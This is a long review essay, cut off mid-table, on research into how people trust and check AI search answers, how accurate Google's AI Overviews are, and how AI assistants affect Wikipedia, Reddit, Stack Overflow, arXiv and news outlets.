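The AI label lowered trust by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. The drop was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a second test, which randomly reassigned people to groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. It is therefore unclear whether people believed an answer less when they thought it was generated. They were somewhat less willing to share it, and that difference was significant in both tests.

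Links raised trust even when one of them was bad. For seven of the questions, the researchers prepared a version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page, and this made no significant difference to the ratings. This evidence is limited because the answer's other links still worked, and the margin of error is wide enough that a bad link could have cancelled about half of the benefit of having links.

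Few participants seem to have checked the links. Those who had them made only about 0.33 more clicks per page than those who didn't, which suggests that they opened roughly one link for every three answers. Links raised trust even in the answer about inflation, where the error was Google's own and not one the researchers had introduced. That answer recommended some policies that governments use against *deflation*, and cited an article about fighting deflation.

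The highlighting imitated a feature of Google's chatbot. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low, but they never tested green highlighting alone. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. The orange-only version lowered trust by 0.34 points more than the mixed version. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the overall drop of 0.16 came almost entirely from the orange-only version.

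People may also have been right to trust these answers less, since the researchers marked claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence. Aral and colleagues describe two other randomised experiments in which AI search halved the time people needed for a task. People were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the AI was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Highlighting the AI's confidence reduced this over-reliance without slowing people down.

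The helpfulness figures changed trust more than the AI label or the links did, even though the figures were random and unrelated to the answer. Participants saw either a figure between 65% and 95% or one between 5% and 35%.

These effects are all small, and participants in Li and Aral's experiment didn't have to act on the answers and lost nothing by believing wrong ones. People with a real decision to make may check more carefully. But the results suggest that people rely on cues they haven't tested, and that a company can change how much people trust an answer without changing its wording.

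### How many people trust AI answers

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. In the week before the survey, 54% had seen a generated answer to a search, and half of those said they trusted such answers. Many said they trusted them because they were fast and drew on large amounts of information. One said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for", which is a judgement about relevance more than truth. Many also said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere.

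Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked through to the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The reverse seems more likely, because people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to verify, or may come to trust the answers because the pages they open agree with them. A third possibility is that people who distrust the answers ignore them and go straight to the ordinary results, so they have nothing to check.

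In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of respondents said they trusted news from chatbots. In Britain, the figure was 6%, according to Press Gazette. Across the whole survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. This gap may exist because trusting people are more likely to start using chatbots, or because users like the answers they get. The 2026 figures don't show that trust has fallen since 2025, because the 2025 question was about search answers on any subject.

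The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of chatbot users who click through to news say they do so to verify facts. A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge how reliable a source is. This is much quicker than investigating the source, but it may be a poor check, because a model that repeated a false claim after rating its source as reliable may well give that source the same rating again.

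### How often people check

Surveys and diaries suggest that people check AI answers less than they check other sources, but the samples are small. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about looking up health information, and 63 of them had used a chatbot for it. Twelve of the 63 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, though with so few people the true share could be from about 11% to 30%. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice, so at least 18 had acted on it without cross-checking.

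Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. This makes the lack of checking less worrying, since people have little reason to check advice they don't intend to follow. Participants rated the different types of source about equally for quality and trustworthiness, so the differences in behaviour probably had other causes.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked participants to spend at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning, and to keep a diary of how they did it. They assigned 40 people to use ChatGPT and 40 to use Google with its AI Overviews turned off. Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished.

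The ChatGPT group described checking a fact 7 times in 98 diary entries, and the Google group 31 times in 140. In four of the ChatGPT group's seven checks, the person compared the answer with what they already knew. In three more entries, participants said they intended to verify something but did not describe doing it.

The two groups also chose information differently. Both often considered whether it was relevant to them (in 44% of ChatGPT entries and 49% of Google entries), but only the Google group mentioned a source's credibility, in 43 entries. One Google user picked a result from the US National Institutes of Health because they knew it was reputable. A list of search results makes this kind of choice easier by showing where each page comes from. It also makes checking quicker, since the next source is one click away. The difference may therefore have less to do with how much people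 trusted ChatGPT than with what they could see and how long a check would take.

Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the diary counts as measurements, because people don't write down everything they do. More people also dropped out of the ChatGPT group, and those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with it. In the final knowledge test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points and the Google group 12.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was clearest on a question about reading a nutrition label, which 57% of the ChatGPT group and 95% of the Google group answered correctly. Yet the ChatGPT group was satisfied at the end of 88% of sessions, compared with 89% for the Google group, so ChatGPT users could hardly tell from their satisfaction that they might have learned less.

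### Where the answers come from

How much checking people should do depends on how good the answers are. Aral and colleagues ran searches in 2024 and 2025 and found that Google's AI Overviews cited fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility sources than traditional results did. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that sorts sites into broad classes. The generated answers also varied less than the text of traditional results, even after the researchers had a model paraphrase a sample of both to make the writing style more uniform.

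Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found the opposite about credibility. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 Overviews. They scored sites from 0 to 1 by combining expert and public ratings, with Reuters at 1 and Facebook at 0.41. Sources cited in the Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the results on the same page. The cited sources scored higher in all 19 subject categories, though the difference was not significant in three.

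Xu and colleagues think their finer scale explains the disagreement. Their choice of searches may also matter, since roughly half were about sport, and Google may have improved its selection in the meantime. Their scores covered only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results, so the comparison leaves out much of what people saw.

The newest evidence on health is less favourable to AI Overviews. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026, and Overviews appeared for 96% of them. They scored the pages the Overviews cited and the top five ordinary results on six signs of credibility, such as naming a qualified author and disclosing funding. The ordinary results did slightly better on four and about the same on two. The Overviews cited more commercial publishers such as WebMD, while the ordinary results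 included more government and academic health sites.

### Support and accuracy

An AI answer can cite a good source and still misreport it. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages. They found that 11% lacked support. The pages did not mention 7% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another about 1.4%. The average Overview made 13 claims, of which between one and two were unsupported. Overviews that cited better sources did not report them noticeably more accurately.

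Agnoli and colleagues found far less support in answers about health. After correcting for their automated checker's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements that had citations, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child's bump on the head. The Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

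The health questions were harder, which probably explains part of the gap between the two audits. The standards also seem to have differed. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview backed it up, while Agnoli and colleagues appear to have required support from a page attached to that particular statement. Both audits tested systems in use in 2026. Earlier tests, of products that have since changed, had much worse results. In one that Aral and colleagues cite, ChatGPT's search feature confidently misattributed 146 of 200 quotations.

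Because a page can support a false claim and a true claim can lack a citation, Agnoli and colleagues measured accuracy as well as support. Their questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with a marking scheme written by physicians for each question. A language model marked the answers. In a separate check, its marks matched physicians' marks slightly more closely than physicians' marks matched one another.

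Google's Overviews earned 54% of the points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. The answers were less wrong than these scores suggest, because 89% of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. The Overviews are also shorter than the chatbot answers that the physicians had in mind. When a question described an emergency, the Overview recommended care with suitable urgency 95% of the time.

The outright errors are more worrying. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22% of those Overviews made such a claim. The error rate across all the Overviews in the study was therefore at least about 13%. At that rate, a two-minute check that always finds the error is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be worse than losing about 15 minutes, as most mistakes about medicines would be.

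Looking for citations was of little use for judging an Overview's accuracy, although citations raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment. An Overview's accuracy and completeness were unrelated to how well the cited pages supported it, and Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Errors in the automated measurements could have hidden a weak relation, and a very weak one did appear among short questions. Readers can still learn something by opening a cited page if the page is reliable.

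Citations were also missing more often where a mistake could do more harm. Of the Overviews on questions the researchers classified as high-risk, 18% had no citations, compared with 6% on those they classified as low-risk. Someone who wants to check an answer without citations has to start a new search, so c rises along with L.

### How generated pages get into the answers

An assistant that searches the web usually finds pages related to the question, adds passages from them to the model's input, and has the model write an answer based on those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If one of the pages is AI-generated, its content can end up in the answer. The reader then sees that content reworded, without the page's address, layout or style, which might have raised doubts about it.

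Allaham and Diakopoulos examined pages cited by four assistants and classed about 16% of them as generated. A typical Overview in Xu and colleagues' study cited eight pages. If each page independently had a 16% chance of being generated, about three quarters of such answers would cite at least one generated page. The true share is probably lower, because generated pages are likely to cluster on certain subjects.

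Assistants may also use pages that a searcher would not see. Xu and colleagues found that 30% of the sites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of results, and that more than half of the cited sites came up only once in 40 days. Little-known sites contain more generated text, so a wider search could bring in more of it. But Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked more often than traditional search to the 1,000 most visited sites, and less often to less popular ones.

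None of this shows that generated pages make answers less accurate. The audits examined only finished answers and did not separate generated sources from human-written ones. To test the effect of generated pages, researchers would have to add them to an assistant's search results, or remove them, and compare the answers.

Because citations are only weakly linked to accuracy, it is also unclear how much the retrieved pages affect the answers. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may rely mostly on what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and then find citations to match. In either case, a bad page in the search results would do less damage than the three steps imply. But generated pages could still affect the answers by entering the training data, and readers would have no citation leading back to them.

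### The case for relying on an assistant

An error rate of 13% does not mean people would do better without the assistant, because they would have to find and read pages themselves, and some of those are wrong too. Agnoli and colleagues compared the credibility of the ordinary results and the Overviews' sources, but they did not mark the ordinary results against the physicians' schemes. A person who opened one of those pages might also have missed important advice or come across a harmful claim.

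An assistant can also consult more sources than most people would. Health overviews in Xu and colleagues' study typically cited 11 pages, whereas searchers often look at only the first three to five results and open one or two. Reading more pages helps if errors on one page are unlikely to recur on the next. For example, if each page has a 20% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, a person who reads one page will be wrong 20% of the time, but an assistant that takes the majority answer from seven pages with independent errors will be wrong only about 3% of the time.

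An assistant may also filter out junk better than a person. It can ignore an attractive layout and compare a page's claims with those of a hospital or a government agency in seconds. The higher credibility scores that Xu and colleagues found are consistent with this, at least for trending topics.

However, the advantage of reading seven pages depends on the pages being independent. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated and AI-assisted pages resembled one another more than other pages did, and websites also copy from each other without AI. If all seven pages repeat the same original, the assistant's answer will cite seven pages but still be wrong 20% of the time, as often as the person who read only one.

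## Communities that check their own content

A forum or an online encyclopedia has a better chance of catching a mistake than an AI assistant does, because readers who know it is wrong can reply, vote or edit. An assistant that summarises several pages containing the same mistake will usually repeat it. Communities can correct mistakes only while enough knowledgeable people keep visiting, and AI assistants now answer many of the questions that used to bring them.

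### How members catch mistakes

Suppose the aspirin patient asks about ibuprofen on a health forum. Most communities let almost anyone open an account and post, so someone soon answers. Other members can vote the answer up or down, add a warning or ask where the advice comes from. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, upvotes earn the author points, and members with enough points can edit other people's posts or vote to close their questions. Moderators, mostly volunteers, remove spam and posts that break the rules. On Wikipedia, readers can correct most articles, and others can undo a bad change using the article's public history.

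The number of readers matters a great deal. If each reader independently has a chance p of noticing a mistake and correcting it, the chance that the mistake survives n readers is

(1 − p)^n

If one reader in 100 would correct a mistake, it has about a 5% chance of remaining after 300 people have read it. With 5% fewer readers, that chance rises only to about 6%, but with 90% fewer it rises to 74%. A busy community can therefore lose some of its readers without becoming much less accurate.

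Real readers are less independent than this. They may share a misconception or defer to an answer that already has many votes. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that ranking by votes can reinforce popular views and hide minority ones. The paper also cites evidence that members break fewer rules later if someone explains why a post was removed, so moderation can prevent some bad posts as well as delete them.

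A model can easily copy much of what makes a single post look trustworthy, including a confident tone, a list of references and a story about personal experience. It is harder to fake a long record of answers that other members found useful, or replies from people who tried the advice. One person Pang and colleagues interviewed trusted community posts because they come with "reputations, votes, and back-and-forth". But someone who controls many accounts can have them vote for and reply to one another. An account run by a model can also earn a high score by giving good answers, so a high score is evidence that an account has been useful but doesn't show that a person runs it.

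### Wikipedia's lost visits

Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in 2024, before most other countries had them. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this difference in timing to estimate how the summaries affected Wikipedia. In the April version of their paper, they used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the change in daily traffic to 52,262 English articles with the change for the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, which had not been exposed to the summaries. They estimated that overviews had cut daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%.

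This figure is probably too high, because it compares numbers of views and English articles started with many more. After Google began testing overviews in March 2024, the average English article lost 242 of its 1,458 daily views, or 17%. The average article in the other languages lost 21 of about 153, or 14%. Subtracting 21 from 242 leaves 221 views, which is 15% of the English starting figure. There is little reason to expect a large English article and a small Hindi one to lose the same number of views. If English traffic had fallen by the same percentage as the rest, it would have ended up only about 4% higher.

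In the October version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared percentages instead, switched to German and French as the comparison languages, and counted only visits that came directly from search engines. With about half a million articles in each comparison, they found that English search traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

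Every comparison points to a fall, but its size is still uncertain. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%. The German and French results would stop being statistically significant if, after the launch, traffic in those languages had drifted apart from English traffic by just over a third of the largest shift seen before it.

The data don't include readers' countries, and many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States. Google also showed overviews for only some searches. The effect on searches with an overview must therefore be larger than 5%, which is consistent with the much bigger drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured on such searches. Wikipedia may also lose views of other articles that visitors from Google would have gone on to open.

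Losing 5% of its readers would directly reduce Wikipedia's ability to correct mistakes only a little, judging by the formula above. The greater danger is that volunteers will write less for a smaller audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that audience size affects how much people contribute, but they did not measure whether editing had declined.

### Reddit's extra comments

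Reddit, by contrast, seems to have gained from AI Overviews. Google lets the overviews cite Reddit's general-audience communities but not its adult ones, although both can appear in ordinary search results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compared 70,683 eligible communities with 34,329 ineligible ones from January 2024 to July 2025. After Google expanded overviews to six more countries in August 2024, eligible communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to the others, a rise of 12.0%. The number of commenters rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mainly from more people commenting.

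Small communities gained the most in percentage terms. In those with 239 to 2,080 subscribers, comments rose by 56%, compared with 10% in the largest group. Zhang and colleagues think overviews led people to communities they would not otherwise have found.

Adult communities are an awkward comparison group. Many exist mainly to share pictures, and about 98% of the people who post in them don't post in general communities. More than a quarter of the estimated gain comes from a decline in the adult communities, not growth in the eligible ones. If something else drew people to general discussions during the same period, such as a higher ranking in Google's ordinary results, the estimated effect of AI Overviews would include that increase. Zhang and colleagues checked three earlier events, including Reddit's content deal with Google and a major update to Google's ranking, and found no similar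 jump in comments. But they looked only at the 30 days before and after each event, so they could have missed a slow effect.

More comments also don't necessarily mean better information. The study did not measure accuracy, and a comment count doesn't distinguish comments written by people from generated ones.

### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow had been losing activity for years, but the decline became much steeper after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four similar ones where they expected ChatGPT to have less effect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months, questions and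 answers on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably larger, since some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too.

The decline since then has been far greater. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI, gives these counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Month | New questions |
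|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, so the counts change over time. For December 2024, Pang and colleagues cite an earlier count of 25,566. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the real decline is probably steeper than the table shows.

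ChatGPT can't explain the whole decline, because monthly questions on Stack Overflow had almost halved before its release. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, attributes the decline partly to the strict reviewing that began in 2014. Members closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. An AI assistant was then attractive because it answers quickly and never rejects a question as a duplicate.

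Pang and colleagues report that Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found a 12% fall in daily visits to Stack Overflow and a fall of over 10% in questions after ChatGPT's release. Reddit's programming communities did not see a similar decline, which Burtch and colleagues attributed to Reddit's stronger social ties. Reddit as a whole had more than 121 million daily users in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues.

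Stack Overflow's owners dispute that it is dying. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), an executive replied that people who predict this mistake a change in how people get to knowledge for the loss of the knowledge itself. More than 24 million old questions are still readable. But programming advice goes out of date, and KIberblick points out that users used to post warnings such as "no longer works from version 3" in public threads. If someone solves the same problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the solution or correct it. Each programmer saves time by asking an assistant, but they stop adding to the site they all used.

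### Facts, experience and company

Wikipedia and Stack Overflow have lost activity while Reddit has gained it. A common explanation is that AI assistants replace websites for looking up settled facts but can't replace them for experience, argument or company. Three sites are too few to test this idea, since they differ in many other ways.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to sort Reddit communities into two groups. Communities counted as fact-based if a reader could get most of the value from the posts without the comments, and as experience-based otherwise. AI Overviews added 17.6 comments a day to experience-based communities and 7.7 to fact-based ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI Overviews affect experience-based communities more, because the sorting rule selected those communities for how much their comments matter. They may have had more comments to begin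 with, and if so, the same percentage rise would add more comments.

Experience-based communities also lost their advantage when Google's search became more conversational. Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, and by the end of the year both types of community were getting 4 to 5 more comments a day than before overviews. People may go to Reddit for experience partly because a short summary leaves out detail, and a chatbot that answers follow-up questions can supply some of it. The data cover only about four months after the release, so this could still change.

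Activity on Stack Overflow fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which models had the most training text. This fits the idea that people ask assistants instead of looking up answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in how members rated posts, and experts cut back about as much as beginners did. This suggests that people didn't take only their simple questions to ChatGPT, since that should have raised the average quality of the remaining posts and left experts as active as before.

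Evidence from forums for the SAT, an American university entrance exam, only partly fits the explanation. Exam questions have settled answers, so students should have stopped asking one another to explain them after ChatGPT's release. *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?* (Koonchanok, 2026) found no immediate drop in such requests on Reddit, although questions about study strategy began to grow faster, as the explanation predicts. Students may have kept asking for help with problems because the early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics, in which case the result is weak evidence about today's models. The study also had no comparison group, and its test for an immediate drop could have missed a gradual one.

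Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 community users, more than half of them in Asia, and interviewed 11. Eight of the 11 said they turned to AI first for quick or factual questions. They went to communities for debates about bugs, judgements about design, and questions where being right really mattered. One started with the community when safety was at stake.

The survey fits less well with the idea that people still came for discussion, because commenting fell more than asking or answering questions. Respondents rated how often they had taken part before and after generative AI appeared. The average rating fell from 3.37 to 2.48 for commenting, from 3.78 to 3.18 for asking questions, and from 3.25 to 2.99 for answering them. These ratings depend on memory, and Pang and colleagues recruited many respondents from the communities themselves, so people who had left altogether were probably under-represented.

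Blind computer users have an unusually strong reason to leave forums, because a screen reader makes them listen to posts one after another. Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* said that a thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes, and the crucial warning might come near the end. All 14 used AI tools daily and only five used forums daily, but they kept returning to forums where other blind people had used the same software. The AI tools sometimes gave visual instructions such as "click the green button" or invented a feature. The study recruited only people who used both, so it can't show how many had given up on forums, but it does show that some people will spend a lot of time to get advice from someone in the same position.

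The explanation is right about what many people say they want from communities, but the boundary between what they take to a community and what they take to an assistant is less fixed than it implies. That boundary shifts as what assistants can do keeps changing.

### The work of keeping a site clean

A moderator may need several minutes to decide whether to keep a post that a model can write in seconds. Some communities try to avoid this work by banning all generated content. Pang and colleagues report that Reddit's r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience do this, and 38 of their survey respondents asked for stricter controls on AI.

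A ban is hard to enforce when people can barely recognise generated text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are generated, and moderators judge each post correctly 59% of the time, like the participants in Kalashnikova and colleagues' experiment. They would remove 59 generated posts and 369 human ones. Experienced moderators probably do better, but users of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, have complained that moderators wrongly deleted their answers as AI-written. Unclear AI policies there also led to a moderators' strike in 2023.

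A Reddit moderator told Pang and colleagues that he and his friends could not promise that the content they approved came from people. His community bans generated content, but he had struggled to decide what to do with some generated illustrations that explained scientific ideas well. Such a ban is a poor substitute for checking accuracy, since it removes good explanations and keeps human mistakes. It is appealing because moderators can enforce it without knowing the subject.

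Strict rules can also discourage future contributors. Each time Stack Overflow's members closed a good question, they saved themselves some work but may have driven away someone who would later have answered questions. A community that keeps out too many newcomers will eventually have too few people to check its content.

### Rationed entry at arXiv

Another way to protect moderators is to limit how much each person can post. The clearest recent example is arXiv, a site where researchers share papers, usually before formal peer review. Its volunteer moderators screen submissions but don't referee them as a journal would. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit. Monthly submissions took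 eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then only two years to reach 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month. This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years.

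One month of data isn't enough to conclude that the cap failed, because there might have been even more submissions without it. But its effect is probably small. Most researchers write fewer than two papers a month, so the cap doesn't restrain them even if AI doubles their output. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and large collaborations will probably take turns submitting, according to telescoper (2026), a blog about astronomy and academic life.

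The cap also applies regardless of a paper's quality. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the amount of science on the site to the amount of time volunteers have. Someone who uses AI to do sound research quickly now has to wait, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. Her objection is fair, but sound papers also need moderating, and without a cap they would wait in the same queue as careless ones.

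Other measures at arXiv do try to judge quality. It now relies on outside peer review to screen review articles and position papers in computer science, which shifts work from its moderators to journals and conferences, The Decoder reports. In May 2026, arXiv also announced penalties for every author listed on a paper that contains clear evidence of unchecked AI text. According to Economist Writing Every Day, this includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make changes. An expert quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubted that arXiv could enforce the rule on such a large scale. The rule should catch careless authors, but more careful ones can delete the leftover remarks in seconds.

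### Whether trust attracts mimics

People who want to mislead readers have most to gain where readers are least suspicious. Suppose a company wants to advertise on a forum by posing as a satisfied customer. Building a believable account costs K, each post reaches A readers, each reader is worth v to the company, and moderators remove the account after N posts on average. The scheme pays if

N × A × v > K

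If an account costs $20 to build, lasts for five posts and earns one cent per reader, it breaks even when each post reaches 400 readers. If software cuts the cost to $2, the account breaks even at 40 readers per post, so even small communities become worth targeting. To bring the threshold back to 400, moderators would have to remove accounts after an average of half a post, which means stopping many of them before they post anything.

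When assistants cite a forum, its comments can reach people who never visit it. Zhang and colleagues found that small communities gained proportionally the most from AI Overviews. If these communities have few moderators, they could be gaining attention faster than they can protect themselves.

There is good evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed on Reddit. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a debate community, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments there. The community banned undisclosed AI comments, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. This case does not show how common undetected AI accounts are.

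The evidence on covert marketing is much weaker. Huxiu quotes the software developer Pieter Levels as saying that promotional bots had taken over Reddit. This is one user's impression, and any simple count would miss bots that pass as people. The growth in comments after August 2024 could reflect more genuine interest, but it could also reflect more automated posting aimed at the communities that assistants cite.

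Suspicion can harm a community even if mimics are rare. Two of the people Pang and colleagues interviewed said that since they could no longer tell whether a community's answers came from AI, they might as well ask an AI directly. Another had moved to smaller specialist groups because "they still feel human". Such groups are less rewarding targets for advertisers, but they are also harder for an outsider like the aspirin patient to find. They also have fewer people to read each answer and notice its mistakes.

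## News outlets and primary sources that readers already know

An established newspaper or government agency is easier to find than a small specialist forum, and a reader who knows its name recognises it almost instantly. The diet model therefore predicts that people will use such sources more as the number of pages that only look reliable grows. A large experiment with a German newspaper found a small effect of this kind, but light readers did not visit more. The wider public, however, is getting more of its news through social media, which it trusts less.

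### How fakes could help a careful outlet

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, present a model in which AI fakes make every news outlet less accurate but increase demand for some of them. The model treats the errors in an outlet's reports as noise, and readers want an outlet less the noisier it is. Fakes could add the same amount of noise to every outlet, but a careful outlet checks its material and lets through only a fraction, α, of that noise.

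Suppose a careful newspaper starts with a noise of 1 and a careless website with a noise of 3, and fakes then add up to 2 to each. If the newspaper lets through a quarter of the added noise and the website lets through all of it, the newspaper's noise rises to 1.5 and the website's to 5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, since it has become less accurate. But they also have more reason than before to choose it over the website, because the gap in noise between the two has grown from 2 to 3.5.

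How careful the newspaper must be depends on how readers compare the two. A statistician combining two independent reports would give each a weight inversely proportional to its noise, measured as variance. The newspaper would get 75% of the weight before the fakes and 77% after. If it let all the noise through, the levels would be 3 and 5, and its share would fall to 62.5%. By this measure, the newspaper gains only if

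α < (newspaper's original noise) / (website's original noise)

In the example, the outlet has to keep out more than two thirds of the added noise. An outlet that was far more accurate than its rivals needs especially good checks to benefit, because even a little extra noise is a large increase over what it had before.

Campante and colleagues also consider outlets that choose how much to spend on checking. More misinformation generally leads these outlets to spend more, and the trustworthy ones can charge higher prices and still sell more.

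Turning to familiar outlets for reliable information depends on readers knowing which ones are careful. *It's All Fake News* (2025) points out that people who grow sceptical of news media turn to alternative channels. Someone who thinks their newspaper spreads falsehoods might respond to a wave of fakes by leaving it. People can also turn away from news altogether. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 42% said they sometimes or often avoid it.

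### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiments

Campante and colleagues tested their idea with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works there. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a short picture quiz. It emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1% of visitors to its website.

The researchers randomly assigned the 17,199 people who took the quiz to one of two versions. The AI version showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one generated image, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither was generated. The geography version showed only real photographs and asked where they came from. People answered 88% of the geography questions correctly but only 28% of the AI questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

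The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6 where the average was already about 5.5. The quiz also slightly lowered trust in news outlets and platforms, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, whose rating fell by about 0.02 points from 2.91 out of 3. With a smaller sample, the researchers could not have distinguished such a small drop from chance.

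The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to records of what they read on the newspaper's site. Over the next three days, taking the AI quiz raised daily visits by 2.5% compared with the geography quiz, or about one extra visit for every three people. The effect then shrank, and by the second week it was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI quiz also had no measurable effect on how much people said they would pay for news.

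The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of people who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who had taken the AI quiz. Because few people cancelled in either group, this meant about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that such a reduction would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. But the difference is only about 35 subscriptions in a group of about 3,000 people, and given the margin of error, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.1 points.

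It is unclear why a four-minute quiz would affect cancellations months later, when its effect on visits had faded. People may think about a subscription only when it comes up for renewal. Participants may also have stayed because they liked the newspaper for offering the quiz, not because they feared fakes elsewhere. Interest in AI is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found no sign that participants went on to read more articles about it.

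About 94% of participants already subscribed, so the experiment also provides little evidence on whether fakes would bring a newspaper new readers. Light readers did not visit more after the AI quiz, while heavy readers made about 2% more visits. The researchers tracked reading only on the newspaper's own site, so they could not see whether people read less elsewhere, as the model implies.

In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern or trust. They present this as a longer-run result, which suggests that the alarm had faded within a year. The margin of error rules out a rise in concern even a third as large as the original.

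A second experiment could show whether the effect extends to subscribers who would not volunteer for a quiz. Its registration, Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), gives a planned sample of about 150,000 subscribers, raised from about 100,000. In September 2025 the team planned to email a third of them an article that used a quiz to teach readers how to spot fake videos, email another third a link to a different article, and send the rest no email. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither it nor the team's July 2026 presentation gives any results.

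Those results are hard to predict because the article teaches a skill. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans and found that the lessons improved participants' ability to tell real images from fakes by up to 13 percentage points. Readers who learn to spot fakes might value the newspaper that taught them, or they might feel less need for a newspaper to check images for them.

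### Suspicion of real photographs

A careful outlet benefits from using real photographs only if readers believe they are real. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), a University of Warwick working paper, tested this with 2,870 British adults. Everyone read the same article about protests in California, taken from The Conversation, a news site written mainly by academics. The researchers randomly varied whether the article had a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, and whether a line underneath gave the picture's origin. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

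| Picture shown | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
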